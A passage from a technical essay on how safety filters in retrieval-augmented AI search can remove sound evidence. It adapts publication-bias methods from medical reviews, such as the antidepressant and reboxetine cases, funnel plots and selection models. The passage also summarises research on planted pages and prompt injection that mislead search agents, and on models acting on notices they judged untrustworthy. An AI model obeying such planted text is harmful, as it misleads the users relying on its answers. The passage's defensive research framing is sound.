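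Edelman's comparison still works on AI search, but it needs more runs. He could attribute every missing page to SafeSearch because the two lists were otherwise the same. AI search is much less stable. Grossman and colleagues repeated identical searches and scored the overlap in sources from 0 (none shared) to 1 (identical sets). Ordinary search averaged 0.78, AI Overviews 0.66 and Gemini 0.46. If an outsider runs a question once with a filter and once without, many of the differences will be due to chance. The outsider has to run each version several times and check whether filtered and unfiltered runs differ more than unfiltered runs differ from each other.

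The filter's error rates at the setting in use, the reasons for each removal and a way to appeal are as useful for a RAG system as they were for a search engine. The operator's log can supply most of these.

Users, however, lose most of their ability to notice a problem themselves. SafeSearch users had chosen to filter their results and could turn the filter off. They saw a list of separate pages, and if the list looked thin or strange, they could read further down or try another search engine. Few people did. Grossman and colleagues cite research showing that over 97% of clicks go to the first page of results. But a few curious users, researchers and site owners were enough to expose SafeSearch's mistakes, because they could see the evidence in the results.

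Readers of a synthesised answer see little evidence that documents are missing. AI Overviews display three sources unless the user asks for more, and the summary reads just as smoothly whether the model had ten good documents or two. Someone who searches for reports of semaglutide overdoses and finds only sellers' pages will probably suspect that something is missing and search again, but has no reason to do so after reading in a fluent paragraph that accidental overdoses are rare.

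## Detecting missing evidence with the methods of systematic reviewers

Readers of medical journals, much like readers of a fluent AI answer, can't tell from what they read which evidence is missing. Medical researchers have spent decades developing ways to detect and prevent such gaps, and some of these also work for document filters.

A systematic review tries to find every study on a question and selects among them by explicit rules. Many reviews include a meta-analysis, which combines the studies' results into one estimate, usually giving more weight to the more precise studies. Publication bias, in which a study's chance of publication depends on its result, distorts that estimate. If disappointing trials stay unpublished, the average of the published ones is too high, however carefully the reviewer calculates it. The psychologist Robert Rosenthal named this the "file drawer problem"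 in 1979. *Prying Open the File Drawer* (Sparks, 2009) describes Rosenthal's worst case, in which the journals contain only the 5% of studies that found an effect by chance, and the other 95% are in researchers' drawers.

### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

Publication bias is hard to measure because unpublished results are usually unavailable. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) avoids this problem by using the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A company that wants to use a trial to support a drug's approval has to register it with the FDA, state its methods in advance and later report the results using those methods. The researchers obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and searched for the matching journal articles.

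| | FDA judged the trial positive | FDA judged it negative or questionable |
|---|---|---|
| Published as positive | 37 | 11 |
| Published as not positive | 0 | 3 |
| Not published | 1 | 22 |
| Total | 38 | 36 |

In the FDA's files, 51% of the trials were positive. In the journals, 48 of 51 were, or 94%.

The formula for the surviving share separates the two causes of this gap. Non-publication removed 3% of the positive trials and 61% of the others, which raised the positive share from 51% to 73%. The rest of the rise, from 73% to 94%, came from the 11 trials that the journals presented as positive although the FDA had not. Nine of those articles omitted the disappointing result on the trial's planned main measure. The other two reported it but gave more prominence to a positive result on another measure. This selective reporting resembles redaction that deletes a caveat and leaves the rest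 of the document.

The size of the drugs' benefit shows the same two steps. Turner and colleagues measured it as the difference between the average scores of patients on the drug and on placebo, divided by the standard deviation of patients' scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

| Trials and source of data | Average effect |
|---|---|
| All 74 trials, FDA data | 0.31 |
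| The 51 published trials, FDA data | 0.37 |
| The 51 published trials, journal data | 0.41 |

The missing trials inflated the drugs' apparent effect by 0.06, and the altered reports inflated it by 0.04. Together they made the drugs look about a third more effective than they were.

Each of the 12 drugs still beat placebo when the researchers combined all its trials, so the study is evidence that the drugs' benefits were exaggerated, not that the drugs were useless. It can't show whether companies failed to submit the unpublished results or journals rejected them. A few of the trials it counted as unpublished had probably appeared, but only in articles covering several trials.

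*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the exercise for 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. All 15 positive trials were published in journals as positive. Of the other 15, seven were published with their true result, six were never published, and two were published only in a joint article that opened with a favourable pooled analysis. The separate results of those two trials began on the fifth page of the article's results section.

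The average effect was still larger in the journals (0.29) than in the FDA's data (0.24), but the inflation had halved from 0.10 to 0.05. It shrank to about zero when the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved, although that choice favours the more successful results. For the two newest drugs, both approved in 2013, they found no reporting bias.

### How unpublished trials changed the verdict on reboxetine

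Missing trials changed the conclusion about the antidepressant reboxetine. Many European countries had approved the drug from 1997 onwards, and a British guideline judged it better than placebo and as good as other antidepressants. Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG), which assesses treatments for the public health system, asked the manufacturer, Pfizer, for a complete list of its trials, which Pfizer did not at first provide. IQWiG knew of at least 16 trials but lacked data on almost two-thirds of their patients, so it declined to reach a verdict in its preliminary report. Pfizer then supplied most of the missing data.

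*Reboxetine for acute treatment of major depression* (Eyding, Lelgemann and colleagues, 2010) reports IQWiG's analysis of 13 trials with 4,098 patients. Data on 74% of those patients had never been published. The table gives odds ratios, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. In the first two rows, a ratio above 1 favours reboxetine. In the third, a ratio above 1 means more patients stopped taking it because of side effects.

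| Comparison | Published trials | All trials |
|---|---|---|
| Remission, against placebo | 2.51 (1.49 to 4.25) | 1.17 (0.91 to 1.51) |
| Remission, against SSRI antidepressants | 0.98 (0.68 to 1.40) | 0.80 (0.67 to 0.96) |
| Stopped because of side effects, against placebo | 0.95 (0.45 to 1.99) | 2.21 (1.45 to 3.37) |

In the published data, reboxetine clearly beat placebo, matched the SSRIs (the most commonly prescribed antidepressants), and led no more patients to stop treatment than placebo did. When the unpublished data were included, its advantage over placebo was no longer statistically significant, it did worse than the SSRIs, and it roughly doubled the odds of stopping because of side effects. The published figure for remission against placebo came from a single trial, while the company held six others that were unpublished.

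Eyding and colleagues concluded that reboxetine was ineffective overall. Pfizer maintained that the drug worked, as PharmaTimes reported in *IQWiG analysis slams Pfizer's antidepressant reboxetine*. "Ineffective" was probably too strong. *Comparative efficacy and acceptability of 21 antidepressant drugs for the acute treatment* (Cipriani, Furukawa and colleagues, 2018), a much larger analysis, found that all 21 drugs did better than placebo, with reboxetine showing the smallest benefit.

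In late 2010, a filter that removed documents that contradicted official guidance would have kept the British guideline and removed the paper that showed what was wrong with it.

### Funnel plots and Egger's test

Most reviewers have no regulator's files to compare with the journals, so they look for signs of missing studies among the published ones. The oldest method, the funnel plot, places each study's estimated effect on the horizontal axis and its standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty, on the vertical axis, with the most precise studies at the top. Small studies scatter widely at the bottom and large ones cluster near the true effect, so an unbiased set looks like an upside-down funnel. If small studies with disappointing results went unpublished, one bottom corner is empty.

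Different people read the same plot differently, which led Egger, Davey Smith and colleagues (1997), in *Bias in meta-analysis detected by a simple, graphical test*, to propose a calculation instead. Let $y_i$ be the effect in study $i$, on a log scale if it is an odds ratio, and $s_i$ its standard error. Egger's test fits a straight line to

$$\frac{y_i}{s_i} = a + b\,\frac{1}{s_i}.$$

Multiplying through by $s_i$ gives $y_i = b + a s_i$. The original regression's slope, $b$, is the effect that a perfectly precise study would find, and its intercept, $a$, measures how much the effect grows as studies become less precise. If small and large studies agree, $a$ should be near zero. Because meta-analyses usually contain few studies, Egger and colleagues treated an intercept as evidence of asymmetry if its P value was below 0.1, instead of the usual 0.05.

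They tried the method on eight meta-analyses for which a large trial later tested the same treatment. The method flagged three of the four meta-analyses that had overstated the benefit and none of the four that the large trials confirmed. This is encouraging, but eight cases are very few.

The reboxetine trials show how the test can go wrong. Eight of them compared response rates on reboxetine and placebo, where "response" means that a patient's depression score at least halved. These figures come from the patient counts that Eyding and colleagues report:

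| Trial | Odds ratio | $s$ | $1/s$ | $y/s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 046 | 1.09 | 0.18 | 5.54 | 0.47 |
| 047 | 1.23 | 0.18 | 5.45 | 1.14 |
| 050 | 0.91 | 0.24 | 4.19 | -0.41 |
| 014 | 2.47 | 0.26 | 3.86 | 3.49 |
| 015 | 1.32 | 0.27 | 3.68 | 1.02 |
| 049 | 1.29 | 0.29 | 3.48 | 0.90 |
| 045 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 3.28 | -0.29 |
| 091 | 11.43 | 0.67 | 1.50 | 3.66 |

An unweighted fit gives an intercept of 3.5 with a P value of 0.09, so the test classes the set as asymmetric. But the set includes the unpublished trials, and Eyding and colleagues thought they had found nearly all the trials. The slope of -0.58 is just as misleading, because it implies an odds ratio of 0.56 in a perfectly precise trial, which is far worse for reboxetine than the result of any of the eight trials.

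Trial 091 causes most of the asymmetry. Its analysis included only 52 patients, all in hospital and more severely depressed than those in the other trials. Without it, the intercept falls to 1.0, with a P value of about 0.7. Eyding and colleagues thought the hospital setting was the most likely reason for the trial's unusual result, and another trial of hospital patients, which was too short for their review, also found a clear benefit. The asymmetry therefore probably reflects a real difference between patients.

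Real differences between small and large studies are a common cause of false alarms. When Egger and colleagues flagged a meta-analysis of specialist care for elderly patients, Stuck, Rubenstein and Wieland (1998) replied that the asymmetry was probably due to real differences between the trials. Small studies may treat sicker patients, deliver the treatment more carefully or use weaker methods, and any of these can make their effects look larger.

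The test can also miss severe bias. Before Pfizer released its data, a reviewer would have had only two published trials with response rates against placebo, 014 and 091. A straight line always fits two points exactly, so the test could not have been used. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that funnel plots of the published trials from the 2008 study showed no sign of larger benefits in smaller trials for any of the 12 drugs, although the FDA's files prove that trials were missing.

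This is probably because there were only about four published trials per drug, and the unpublished trials were nearly the same size as the published ones (a median of 146 patients versus 153). A funnel plot reveals bias only if small studies are more likely to be missing than large ones. If size makes no difference, the funnel shifts sideways but stays symmetrical.

Reviewers therefore often skip the funnel plot when they have few studies. For example, *Exploring the impact of physical exercise regimens on health-related quality of life*, a review of exercise after cancer surgery, planned funnel plots only for analyses with more than ten studies and noted that even ten is probably too few.

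### Filling the gap with trim-and-fill

Trim-and-fill also estimates the results of the missing studies. It removes the most extreme studies from the fuller side of the funnel until the rest look symmetrical, and takes their centre as the corrected effect. It then puts the removed studies back and adds a mirror image of each on the other side of the centre. For example, if the centre is 0.2 and a small study with an effect of 0.8 was removed, the method adds an imaginary study with an effect of -0.4 and the same standard error.

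Trim-and-fill is useful for seeing how much a few missing studies could matter, but the added studies are only as believable as the assumption that the funnel would have been symmetrical if nothing were missing. When real differences between studies cause the asymmetry, the method can add studies that nobody ran. A mirror image of trial 091, for example, would be a trial in which reboxetine did enormous harm. When the funnel is symmetrical despite the bias, as it was for the 12 antidepressants, the method adds no studies.

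### Selection models

A selection model starts from how studies go missing. The reviewer specifies how a study's chance of publication depends on its result, then works out which true effect would have produced the published record. Let $f(y \mid \theta)$ be the distribution of results that studies would produce if the true effect were $\theta$, and let $w(y)$ be the chance that a study with result $y$ gets published. The published results then follow

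$$f_{\text{pub}}(y \mid \theta) = \frac{w(y)\,f(y \mid \theta)}{\int w(u)\,f(u \mid \theta)\,du}.$$

Multiplying every $w$ by the same constant changes nothing, so only the relative chances matter.

The antidepressant trials make a good example because the answer is known. Suppose, for simplicity, that every trial had 150 patients in two equal groups and that all the drugs worked equally well. The standard error of each trial's effect is about 0.163, and a result is statistically significant if it exceeds 0.32. With a true effect of 0.31, about 48% of trials would be significant, close to the 51% that the FDA judged positive. The significant results would average 0.45 and the others 0.19.

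If trials were published at the rates in the 2008 study, 37 out of 38 for positive trials and 14 out of 36 for the rest, the published results would average 0.37. Turner and colleagues found the same average when they applied the FDA's data to the published trials.

A reviewer has to do this calculation in reverse, starting from the published average of 0.37 and an assumption about how likely non-significant trials were to be published compared with significant ones. They were actually about 40% as likely. The table shows how the estimate changes if the reviewer assumes a different percentage.

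| Assumed chance of publication for a non-significant trial, relative to a significant one | Estimated true effect |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.37 |
| 80% | 0.36 |
| 40% | 0.31 |
| 10% | 0.23 |

The correct assumption about publication rates recovers the true effect, but a wrong one can leave most of the bias in place or overcorrect. With many studies, a reviewer can estimate the publication rates from the results themselves, for example from a shortage of results that just miss significance. With only ten or so studies, the corrected effect depends heavily on the assumption, so it is better to report the effect under a range of assumptions, as in the table, than to report a single corrected number.

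Selection models also assume that the published results are accurate. A reviewer without the FDA's files would have started from the journals' average of 0.41. Even with the correct 40%, the model would have given 0.36, because it cannot correct for articles that reported negative trials as positive.

By January 2013, researchers had proposed nearly 100 graphical and statistical methods for detecting or correcting reporting biases, according to *Investigating and dealing with publication bias and other reporting biases in meta-analyses* (Page, Sterne and colleagues, 2020). Few had been tested on cases where the true amount of missing evidence was known.

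### Registration, rules fixed in advance and flow diagrams

Because these tests are so unreliable, it is safer to record studies before anyone knows their results. Page and colleagues call studies identified this way an inception cohort. Some results may still be unavailable, but a reviewer can count how many are missing. The FDA's files provided such a record, which made the 2008 study possible.

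Public registries extend the idea to all researchers. ClinicalTrials.gov, the American registry, opened in 2000, but few researchers used it at first. In 2004 an international committee of medical journal editors announced that trials would have to be registered in advance to be eligible for publication, and the following year registrations rose by 73% in five months. A 2007 American law made registration compulsory for many trials and required public reporting of basic results. The 2022 follow-up attributes much of the drop in bias to these changes, but notes that antidepressant makers also faced lawsuits and bad publicity over hidden trials.

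Enforcement has been weak. By the time of the follow-up, the American government had left uncollected more than $5 billion in fines for unreported results. Registration doesn't ensure full reporting either. Page and colleagues describe a check of 67 trials in five leading medical journals, which found that results were missing for 42% of the outcomes the researchers had said in advance they would measure.

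Reviewers can also introduce bias by deciding which studies to exclude after seeing the results. To prevent this, they can write the exclusion rules into a protocol before the search. In the reboxetine review, two people independently screened every record against criteria such as patient type, comparison drug and trial length, none of which depended on whether reboxetine had worked. The protocol also named hospital treatment as something that might change the drug's effect, so when Eyding and colleagues later left trial 091 out of their combined response rate, readers could see that they had a reason other than its awkward result.

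Reviewers then account for every exclusion in a flow diagram. PRISMA, the standard reporting guideline for systematic reviews, calls for one that shows how many records the search found, how many the reviewers excluded at each stage and why. The reboxetine review's diagram begins with 4,347 records. Removing duplicates left 2,596, and a first screening cut these to 713 articles about patients with depression. The reviewers excluded 700 of those for stated reasons:

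| Reason for exclusion | Articles |
|---|---|
| Wrong comparison treatment | 215 |
| Wrong drug | 172 |
| Not a double-blind randomised trial | 165 |
| Wrong condition | 65 |
| Too short | 36 |
| No full publication | 30 |
| Language | 11 |
| Patients not randomised again | 4 |
| No relevant outcome | 2 |

The remaining 13 articles described only 10 trials, since some trials had produced several articles. Adding the manufacturer's unpublished studies and removing four that addressed other questions brought the total to 13 trials. Readers can use the diagram to see where the reviewers could have lost something important. The 30 articles with no full publication deserve more suspicion than the 172 about the wrong drug, because disappointing results may have kept the full versions from appearing. The diagram also lists 16 publications from the first screening as "not available", separately from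 those judged irrelevant.

### Judging whether the missing evidence matters

Knowing that studies are missing doesn't settle whether they would change the conclusion. *ROB-ME* (short for "Risk Of Bias due to Missing Evidence"), which Page, Sterne and colleagues published in 2023, is a structured way of making that judgement. It has four steps:

1. Choose the meta-analyses to assess, ideally before the review begins, and define which results belong in each.
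2. Draw up a table of every eligible study, showing whether its result is available and, if it isn't, the likely reason.
3. Consider whether there may be further studies that the search never found.
4. Answer eight questions about each meta-analysis and rate its risk of bias as "low", "high" or "some concerns".

The first four questions deal with what Page and colleagues call "known unknowns", studies that the reviewers have identified but whose results are missing. The reviewers consider why each result is missing and whether including it would noticeably change the combined estimate. Missing pain results are probably cause for suspicion if the trial's plan listed pain and its article says only that the groups did not differ, but not if the trial never measured pain.

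The other four questions cover "unknown unknowns", the studies that nobody has identified. Funnel plots and selection models provide supporting evidence for these questions but don't settle them. Page and colleagues expect the known unknowns to take the most work and to be the most informative, because estimating the effect of a missing result from a known trial is much easier than estimating the effect of an unknown number of unknown trials.

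ROB-ME produces a reasoned judgement rather than a corrected estimate, and two careful reviewers may disagree. Page and colleagues therefore recommend that at least two people complete the assessment independently and publish their reasons.

### Applying the methods to a filter

A filter's operator has a big advantage over most reviewers, because the operator can read the documents the filter removed. The log of the candidate pool lists every document before the filter acts, which makes it an inception cohort. IQWiG had to negotiate with a drug company for the same kind of access.

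With the log, the operator can also make the three-way comparison used in the 2008 study, by measuring the average stance of the whole pool, the average stance of the documents that survived the filter, and the stance of the answer. The difference between the first two shows the effect of the filter, which corresponds to the effect of trials missing from the journals. Comparing the surviving documents with the answer shows what the model did with them, much as the 11 misleading articles changed the results they reported. Because stance scores for answers and documents may not be directly comparable, the operator should also score the answer that the model gives from the full pool.

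The flow diagram transfers almost unchanged. Here is what one might look like for a contested question, with stance added for the relevant documents:

| Stage | Documents | Supporting | Opposing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by the search | 120 | | |
| Removed as duplicates | 38 | | |
| Removed as off topic | 41 | | |
| Relevant documents | 41 | 20 | 21 |
| Removed: dangerous instructions | 2 | 1 | 1 |
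| Removed: suspected planted text | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Removed: unreliable source | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Removed: classifier timed out | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Passed the safety filter | 28 | 16 | 12 |

The supporting share rises from 49% to 57% because all six documents that the source rule removed opposed the claim. They may all come from one bad website, in which case the rule is working, or the rule may be rejecting sound publishers on one side of the debate. The operator can find out by reading the six documents, but could not tell which ones to check from a log that recorded only "13 removed".

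Setting the rules in advance matters for filters too, because an operator who adjusts the source list after seeing the resulting answers can unintentionally select evidence by its conclusion. Recording the rule, the threshold and the reason for each change makes this easier to detect.

The statistical tests transfer much less well. Funnel plots, Egger's test and trim-and-fill all need a standard error for each study, and a web page has none. A page's length or its site's popularity is a poor substitute, because neither determines how far the page's stance should vary by chance. A lopsided plot of stance against such a measure would have no clear meaning.

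The logic behind Egger's test could help an auditor who can see the filter's scores and the surviving documents, but not the removed ones. Small studies are informative in a meta-analysis because they are the most likely to go unpublished. Among the documents that survive a filter, those that scored just below the threshold were the most at risk of removal. If 60% of the low-scoring survivors support a claim but 90% of those just below the threshold do, the removed documents probably mostly supported it too. This assumes that the trend continues past the threshold, which is no safer than a reviewer's assumptions about publication. The trend gives the auditor a reason to ask for the removed documents, but the auditor would still need to read them to find out what they support.

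Selection models are a better fit because they don't depend on size and because an operator can measure a filter's removal rates, whereas a reviewer usually has to guess at publication rates. If the removal probabilities are logged, the operator can use them to correct the estimate directly. An operator can also test these methods by hiding the removed documents from an analyst and comparing the analyst's estimate with the full pool, a check that the methods' developers could seldom make.

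Copying is a harder problem. A meta-analysis normally treats each trial as independent, so reviewers try to avoid counting the same trial twice. The reboxetine reviewers traced 13 articles back to 10 trials, and Turner and colleagues matched articles to trials by drug, dose, number of patients and lead investigator. Web pages often copy one another, and they rarely identify their origins as clearly as these articles did.

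A rough calculation shows how much this can matter. If the stances of $n$ documents have an average correlation of $\rho$ with one another, an average over them is about as precise as an average over

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent documents. With ten documents and a correlation of 0.8, that is 1.2. An analyst who treated the ten as independent would be far too confident about which way the evidence leans. Grouping near-copies, as in a balance test, helps, but pages that report the same study in different words belong together too.

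ROB-ME's two kinds of unknown also apply to a filter. The known unknowns are the documents in the removal log. The unknown unknowns are whatever never entered the pool, such as pages behind crawler blocks and results that nobody published. Had a RAG system existed in 2009, it could have retrieved every relevant web page about reboxetine, with no filter, and still given the wrong answer. For questions about drugs, an operator can reduce that risk by including trial registries and regulators' reviews in the search, since these sometimes contain results that no journal has published.

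## Choosing a remedy and checking that it works

If an audit shows that a filter makes answers worse, the operator can change the threshold, label documents instead of removing them, replace the lost documents, disclose the removals, correct the evidence statistically, or have the system abstain. Most of these remedies can be combined. None of them fixes a classifier that mistakes a gambling helpline's pages for a casino's, so if the wrongly removed documents share an obvious feature, the operator should fix the classifier first.

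### Setting the threshold by cost

Raising the threshold is the easiest remedy, and it restores sound documents that the filter only just rejected. However, it also lets in a larger number of harmful ones, and it does not restore a sound document that the classifier scores at 0.99.

The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let $p$ be the probability that a document is harmful, $H$ the cost of admitting a harmful document and $L$ the cost of losing a legitimate one. Admitting the document costs $pH$ on average, and removing it costs $(1-p)L$. Removal is the cheaper choice when

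$$pH > (1-p)L.$$

Writing $r$ for $H/L$ and rearranging gives the rule: remove the document when

$$p > \frac{1}{1+r}.$$

If admitting a harmful document is nine times as bad as losing a legitimate one, $r = 9$ and the threshold is 10%. About nine in ten documents just above that threshold are legitimate, and the operator accepts losing them. If the two mistakes are equally bad, $r = 1$ and the threshold is 50%.

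The rule requires the actual probability that a document is harmful, and a classifier's score often differs from it. The operator can check by comparing scores with the labelled audit sample. If 20% of the documents that score around 0.5 are harmful, a score of 0.5 corresponds to $p = 0.2$.

The rule can also be used in reverse, to find how high $r$ must be to justify a stricter setting. At the rates in the 2002 test of school blocking software, moving from the least restrictive setting to the intermediate one makes sense if $r$ is above about 29. Moving from the intermediate setting to the strictest one loses another 182 good documents to catch another 0.4 of a bad one, which makes sense only if $r$ is above about 450.

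The ratio depends on the model as well as the document. In tests by Dong and colleagues, a planted page produced an unsafe outcome 90.5% of the time in the worst configuration and 4.6% in the best. If unsafe outcomes are equally harmful in both, admitting a bad page does about 20 times as much expected harm in the worst configuration. A ratio of 9 in that configuration becomes about 0.46 in the best, which raises the threshold from 10% to 69%. Switching to a more resilient model is therefore a good reason to revisit the threshold.

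The right threshold also depends on the other documents retrieved. Losing one of five pages that make the same point does little harm, but losing the last page on one side can reverse the answer, as happened with Llama 3.1 405B on the Affordable Care Act. If losing that last page is nine times as bad as an ordinary loss, $r$ falls from 9 to 1 and the threshold for removing it rises from 10% to 50%. The filter would remove a page with a 30% chance of being harmful if four similar ones remained, but keep it if it were the last on its side.

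A forger could exploit the higher threshold, because a lone page that disputes a settled fact is by definition the last opposing document. Such a page also has more influence than one page among many, so $H$ rises along with $L$, and if both rise ninefold the threshold stays the same. The higher threshold therefore suits contested questions and ordinary doubts about quality. For suspected planted instructions, it is safer to keep the strict threshold and have a person read the page.

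### Labelling and demoting

A warning label leaves the whole document in the model's context, so a false positive does much less harm. But models often ignore these labels.

Dong and colleagues used their benchmark, SAFESEARCH (unrelated to Google's SafeSearch), to compare a warning with a filter. It has 300 test cases, 60 each for advertising, biased content, harmful instructions, prompt injection and misinformation. They kept a case only if its planted page misled a baseline agent that behaved safely without it. Across the agents they tested, unsafe outcomes averaged 0.81% without the planted page, so nearly all the harm came from that page. The warning, a general reminder about unreliable websites, did little. The filter, a GPT-4.1-mini detector, roughly halved unsafe outcomes even though it missed most of the planted pages.

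That comparison favours filtering, but the rate of unsafe outcomes doesn't show how many genuine pages the detector removed. The reminder was also general, whereas a label on each document would show the model which page to doubt.

Results for labels on individual documents are mixed. *CrAM* (2024) tested three ways of handling one false document among four sound ones: giving the model credibility information in the prompt, excluding the document, and reducing the weight the model's attention mechanism gives it. Reducing the attention weight worked best on all three models, which had 7 to 13 billion parameters. This method requires access to the model's internals, so someone who rents a commercial model can't use it. In *ConflictScore* (2026), having a model assess each document's trustworthiness before rewriting its answers raised a truthfulness score only from 85.03 to 85.19.

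Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief*, found that models often act on notices they have judged untrustworthy. They gave five models 196 false notices and asked them to rate each one and then act on it. The models took the harmful action in 27% to 99% of the cases they had rated untrustworthy. The rating step still helped somewhat, because harmful actions rose by 15 percentage points on average without it. Dong and colleagues saw a similar association in summaries of GPT-5-mini's reasoning. Its answers were unsafe in 15% of trials when it discussed the credibility of sources and in 35% when it didn't, although harder cases could explain part of the difference.

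Training a model to use credibility labels may help. *Not All Contexts Are Equal* (2024) trained models to use labels of high, medium and low credibility. But the labels in its training data were based partly on how well each passage matched the question, which measures relevance rather than reliability.

Labels can also bring back the bias they were meant to avoid. *CrEst* (2025) gives a document more credibility the more closely it agrees with the other retrieved documents. On a contested question, such a method will give the minority view less credibility, and it fails outright if most of the documents are unreliable.

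Demoting documents by source is a milder form of removing them. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiply each document's similarity to the question by a reliability weight for its type of source. For example, a forum page with a similarity of 0.9 and a weight of 0.5 would score 0.45 and rank below a journal page with a similarity of 0.6 and a weight of 1. On a collection of 120 health documents, this raised the share of good documents in the top five from 48% to 72%. The collection is tiny, and the method needs metadata that identifies the bad sources. Like a filter, it also pushes a sound forum page out of the top five.

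Another approach is to judge each claim separately, so that one false sentence doesn't rule out a whole page. *ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits documents into statements with a subject, a relation and an object, scores each statement for relevance and credibility, and builds the answer from the best ones. In tests on three sets of multi-step questions with added misinformation, the method was more accurate than the alternatives tested. But a statement such as "drug X – causes – liver failure" can easily lose the detail that the patient took ten times the normal dose, so the operator should check whether the statements keep such caveats.

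### Replacing what the filter removed

The simplest way to replace lost documents is to filter a longer list before cutting it down. *From Questions to Trust Reports* (2026) describes a system that searches the top 100 results for three documents that a model judged relevant and whose domains have a trust score of at least 0.7. Lower-ranked pages replace the rejected ones.

This restores the number of documents, but to restore the balance, the operator has to search specifically for the missing side. Naphade argues that systems should retrieve dissenting views deliberately, because ordinary retrieval seldom returns them. One way to do this is to set a quota for each side, if enough sound documents exist.

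More searching can also reduce the need for a strict filter. When Dong and colleagues let GPT-4.1-mini decide how often to search, a planted page produced unsafe outcomes in about 74% of trials, whether the limit was three, six or nine searches. When they forced it to use every search, the rate fell to 49.9% with three searches and 36.7% with nine. The extra results probably diluted the bad page or contradicted it. Extra searches don't remove legitimate pages, but they take time and cost money, and in the *DeclineCraft* experiment they made models less likely to say when they had no answer.

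### Telling the model and the user what is missing

There seems to be no published experiment on how a model's answers change when it is told that a safety filter removed documents. The case for such notices rests on related results, which are encouraging but leave many questions unanswered.

The closest evidence comes from Min and colleagues, who tested whether models treat a partial list as complete. In some pairs of cases, the text stated whether the list was complete. In others, the model had to infer this from the kind of source, such as a "master index" or a "highlights digest". The table shows how often models judged both the complete and the partial version in a pair correctly.

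| Model | Stated outright, plain prompt | Stated outright, with rule and reasoning | Implied by source, with rule and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 45.4% | 94.9% | 8.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.0% | 100.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 3.8% | 99.4% | 6.4% |

An explicit statement worked almost perfectly, but only when the prompt also explained what follows from it. A notice should therefore say that documents are missing and that their absence is not evidence for a "no" answer. A more cautious prompt, which told Qwen to answer "unknown" whenever it was uncertain, reduced false "no" answers from 26.9% to 13.0% but raised false "unknown" answers from 13.2% to 30.6%.

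Wording can strongly affect whether a model answers. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) varied how a conversation presented a prior claim. When the evidence was neutral, an insistent user raised one model's abstention rate by 41.3 percentage points, while a confident earlier statement from the assistant lowered another model's rate by 31.9 points. These claims were about the answer rather than about missing documents, but an operator should still test several phrasings of a notice before choosing one.

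Timing probably matters too. *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) took 33 claims that a Qwen model had made and continued each conversation in several ways. The model changed all 33 claims when given evidence that ruled them out, but none when given a reply of the same length and format that carried no information. A bare notice may be just as ineffective if it arrives after the model has settled on an answer, so it should be in the context from the start.

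A notice also has to be specific enough to use. In *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), filters at two AI providers rejected prompts containing up to 1,024 ordinary encyclopedia passages. The error messages didn't identify the passages responsible, and tracing one provider's block to individual passages took 105 requests. For a RAG system, a better notice might read: "The safety filter removed 3 of 9 documents, 2 as suspected planted text and 1 because the check timed out." The exact scores and triggers should go only to auditors, because a forger could use them to improve the next attempt.

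Users are harder to warn effectively. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) argues that people will probably click warnings away, as they do with cookie banners. Google's search banners also appeared inconsistently for identical queries, so users could not learn anything reliable from them. Users would soon ignore a notice shown on every answer. It makes more sense to show one when the filter has removed all the documents supporting one side of a contested question, or when a sufficiency detector such as RINSE rates the evidence as adequate before filtering but not afterwards.

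### Correcting the estimate

Statistical correction is useful when the operator knows how the system selects documents and wants to know which way the whole pool leans. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, developed a method for agents that choose what to read, called Causal Evidence Selection Correction (CESS). It estimates the average stance of the candidate pool from the documents an agent opened:

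1. Before the search, a prediction model assigns a stance score to every document in the pool, using information such as its title. The average of these predictions is $\bar m$.
2. During the search, the system logs two probabilities for each document the agent opens: the chance of choosing that document in round $t$, written $p_t$, and the chance that the search would last until that round, written $s_t$.
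3. For each opened document, the method compares the true score $Y_t$ with the prediction $m_t$. It gives the error more weight if the document was unlikely to be chosen or the round unlikely to be reached.
4. It averages these weighted errors over the maximum number of rounds, $K$, and adds the result to the average prediction. With $N$ documents in the pool and $T$ rounds completed, the raw estimate is

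$$\hat\theta = \bar m + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{Y_t - m_t}{N\,p_t\,s_t}.$$

5. Because a short search gives an erratic estimate, the method keeps only part of the correction, typically about half, and limits the result to the range from -1 to +1.

Suppose a pool has five supporting documents (+1) and five opposing ones (-1), and every prediction is 0. In each round, the agent has a 16% chance of opening each supporting document and a 4% chance of opening each opposing one. Over many searches, the documents it reads average +0.6, but the pool's average is 0. In the formula, each supporting document counts as $1/(10 \times 0.16) = 0.625$ and each opposing one as $-1/(10 \times 0.04) = -2.5$. Since 80% of the choices are supporting, the long-run average is $0.8 \times 0.625 - 0.2 \times 2.5 = 0$, which matches the pool's. Step 5 is needed because single searches vary widely. A search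 of four rounds gives +0.63 if every document supports the claim and -0.94 if only two do.

Xiao and colleagues tested the method on 200 questions from medical systematic reviews and on a public research agent that searched for arguments about 36 debate topics. The table shows the average error relative to the true pool average.

| Estimate | Medical reviews | Public agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the documents read | 0.174 | 0.573 |
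| Predictions alone | 0.257 | 0.240 |
| CESS | 0.158 | 0.229 |

CESS reduced the error by 9.2% on the medical reviews and by 60.1% with the public agent, but the predictions alone achieved nearly all of the second reduction without using anything the agent read. In another test, with searches of up to ten rounds, a simpler method moved the average of the documents read towards the typical value for other questions. Its error was 0.243, compared with 0.310 for CESS.

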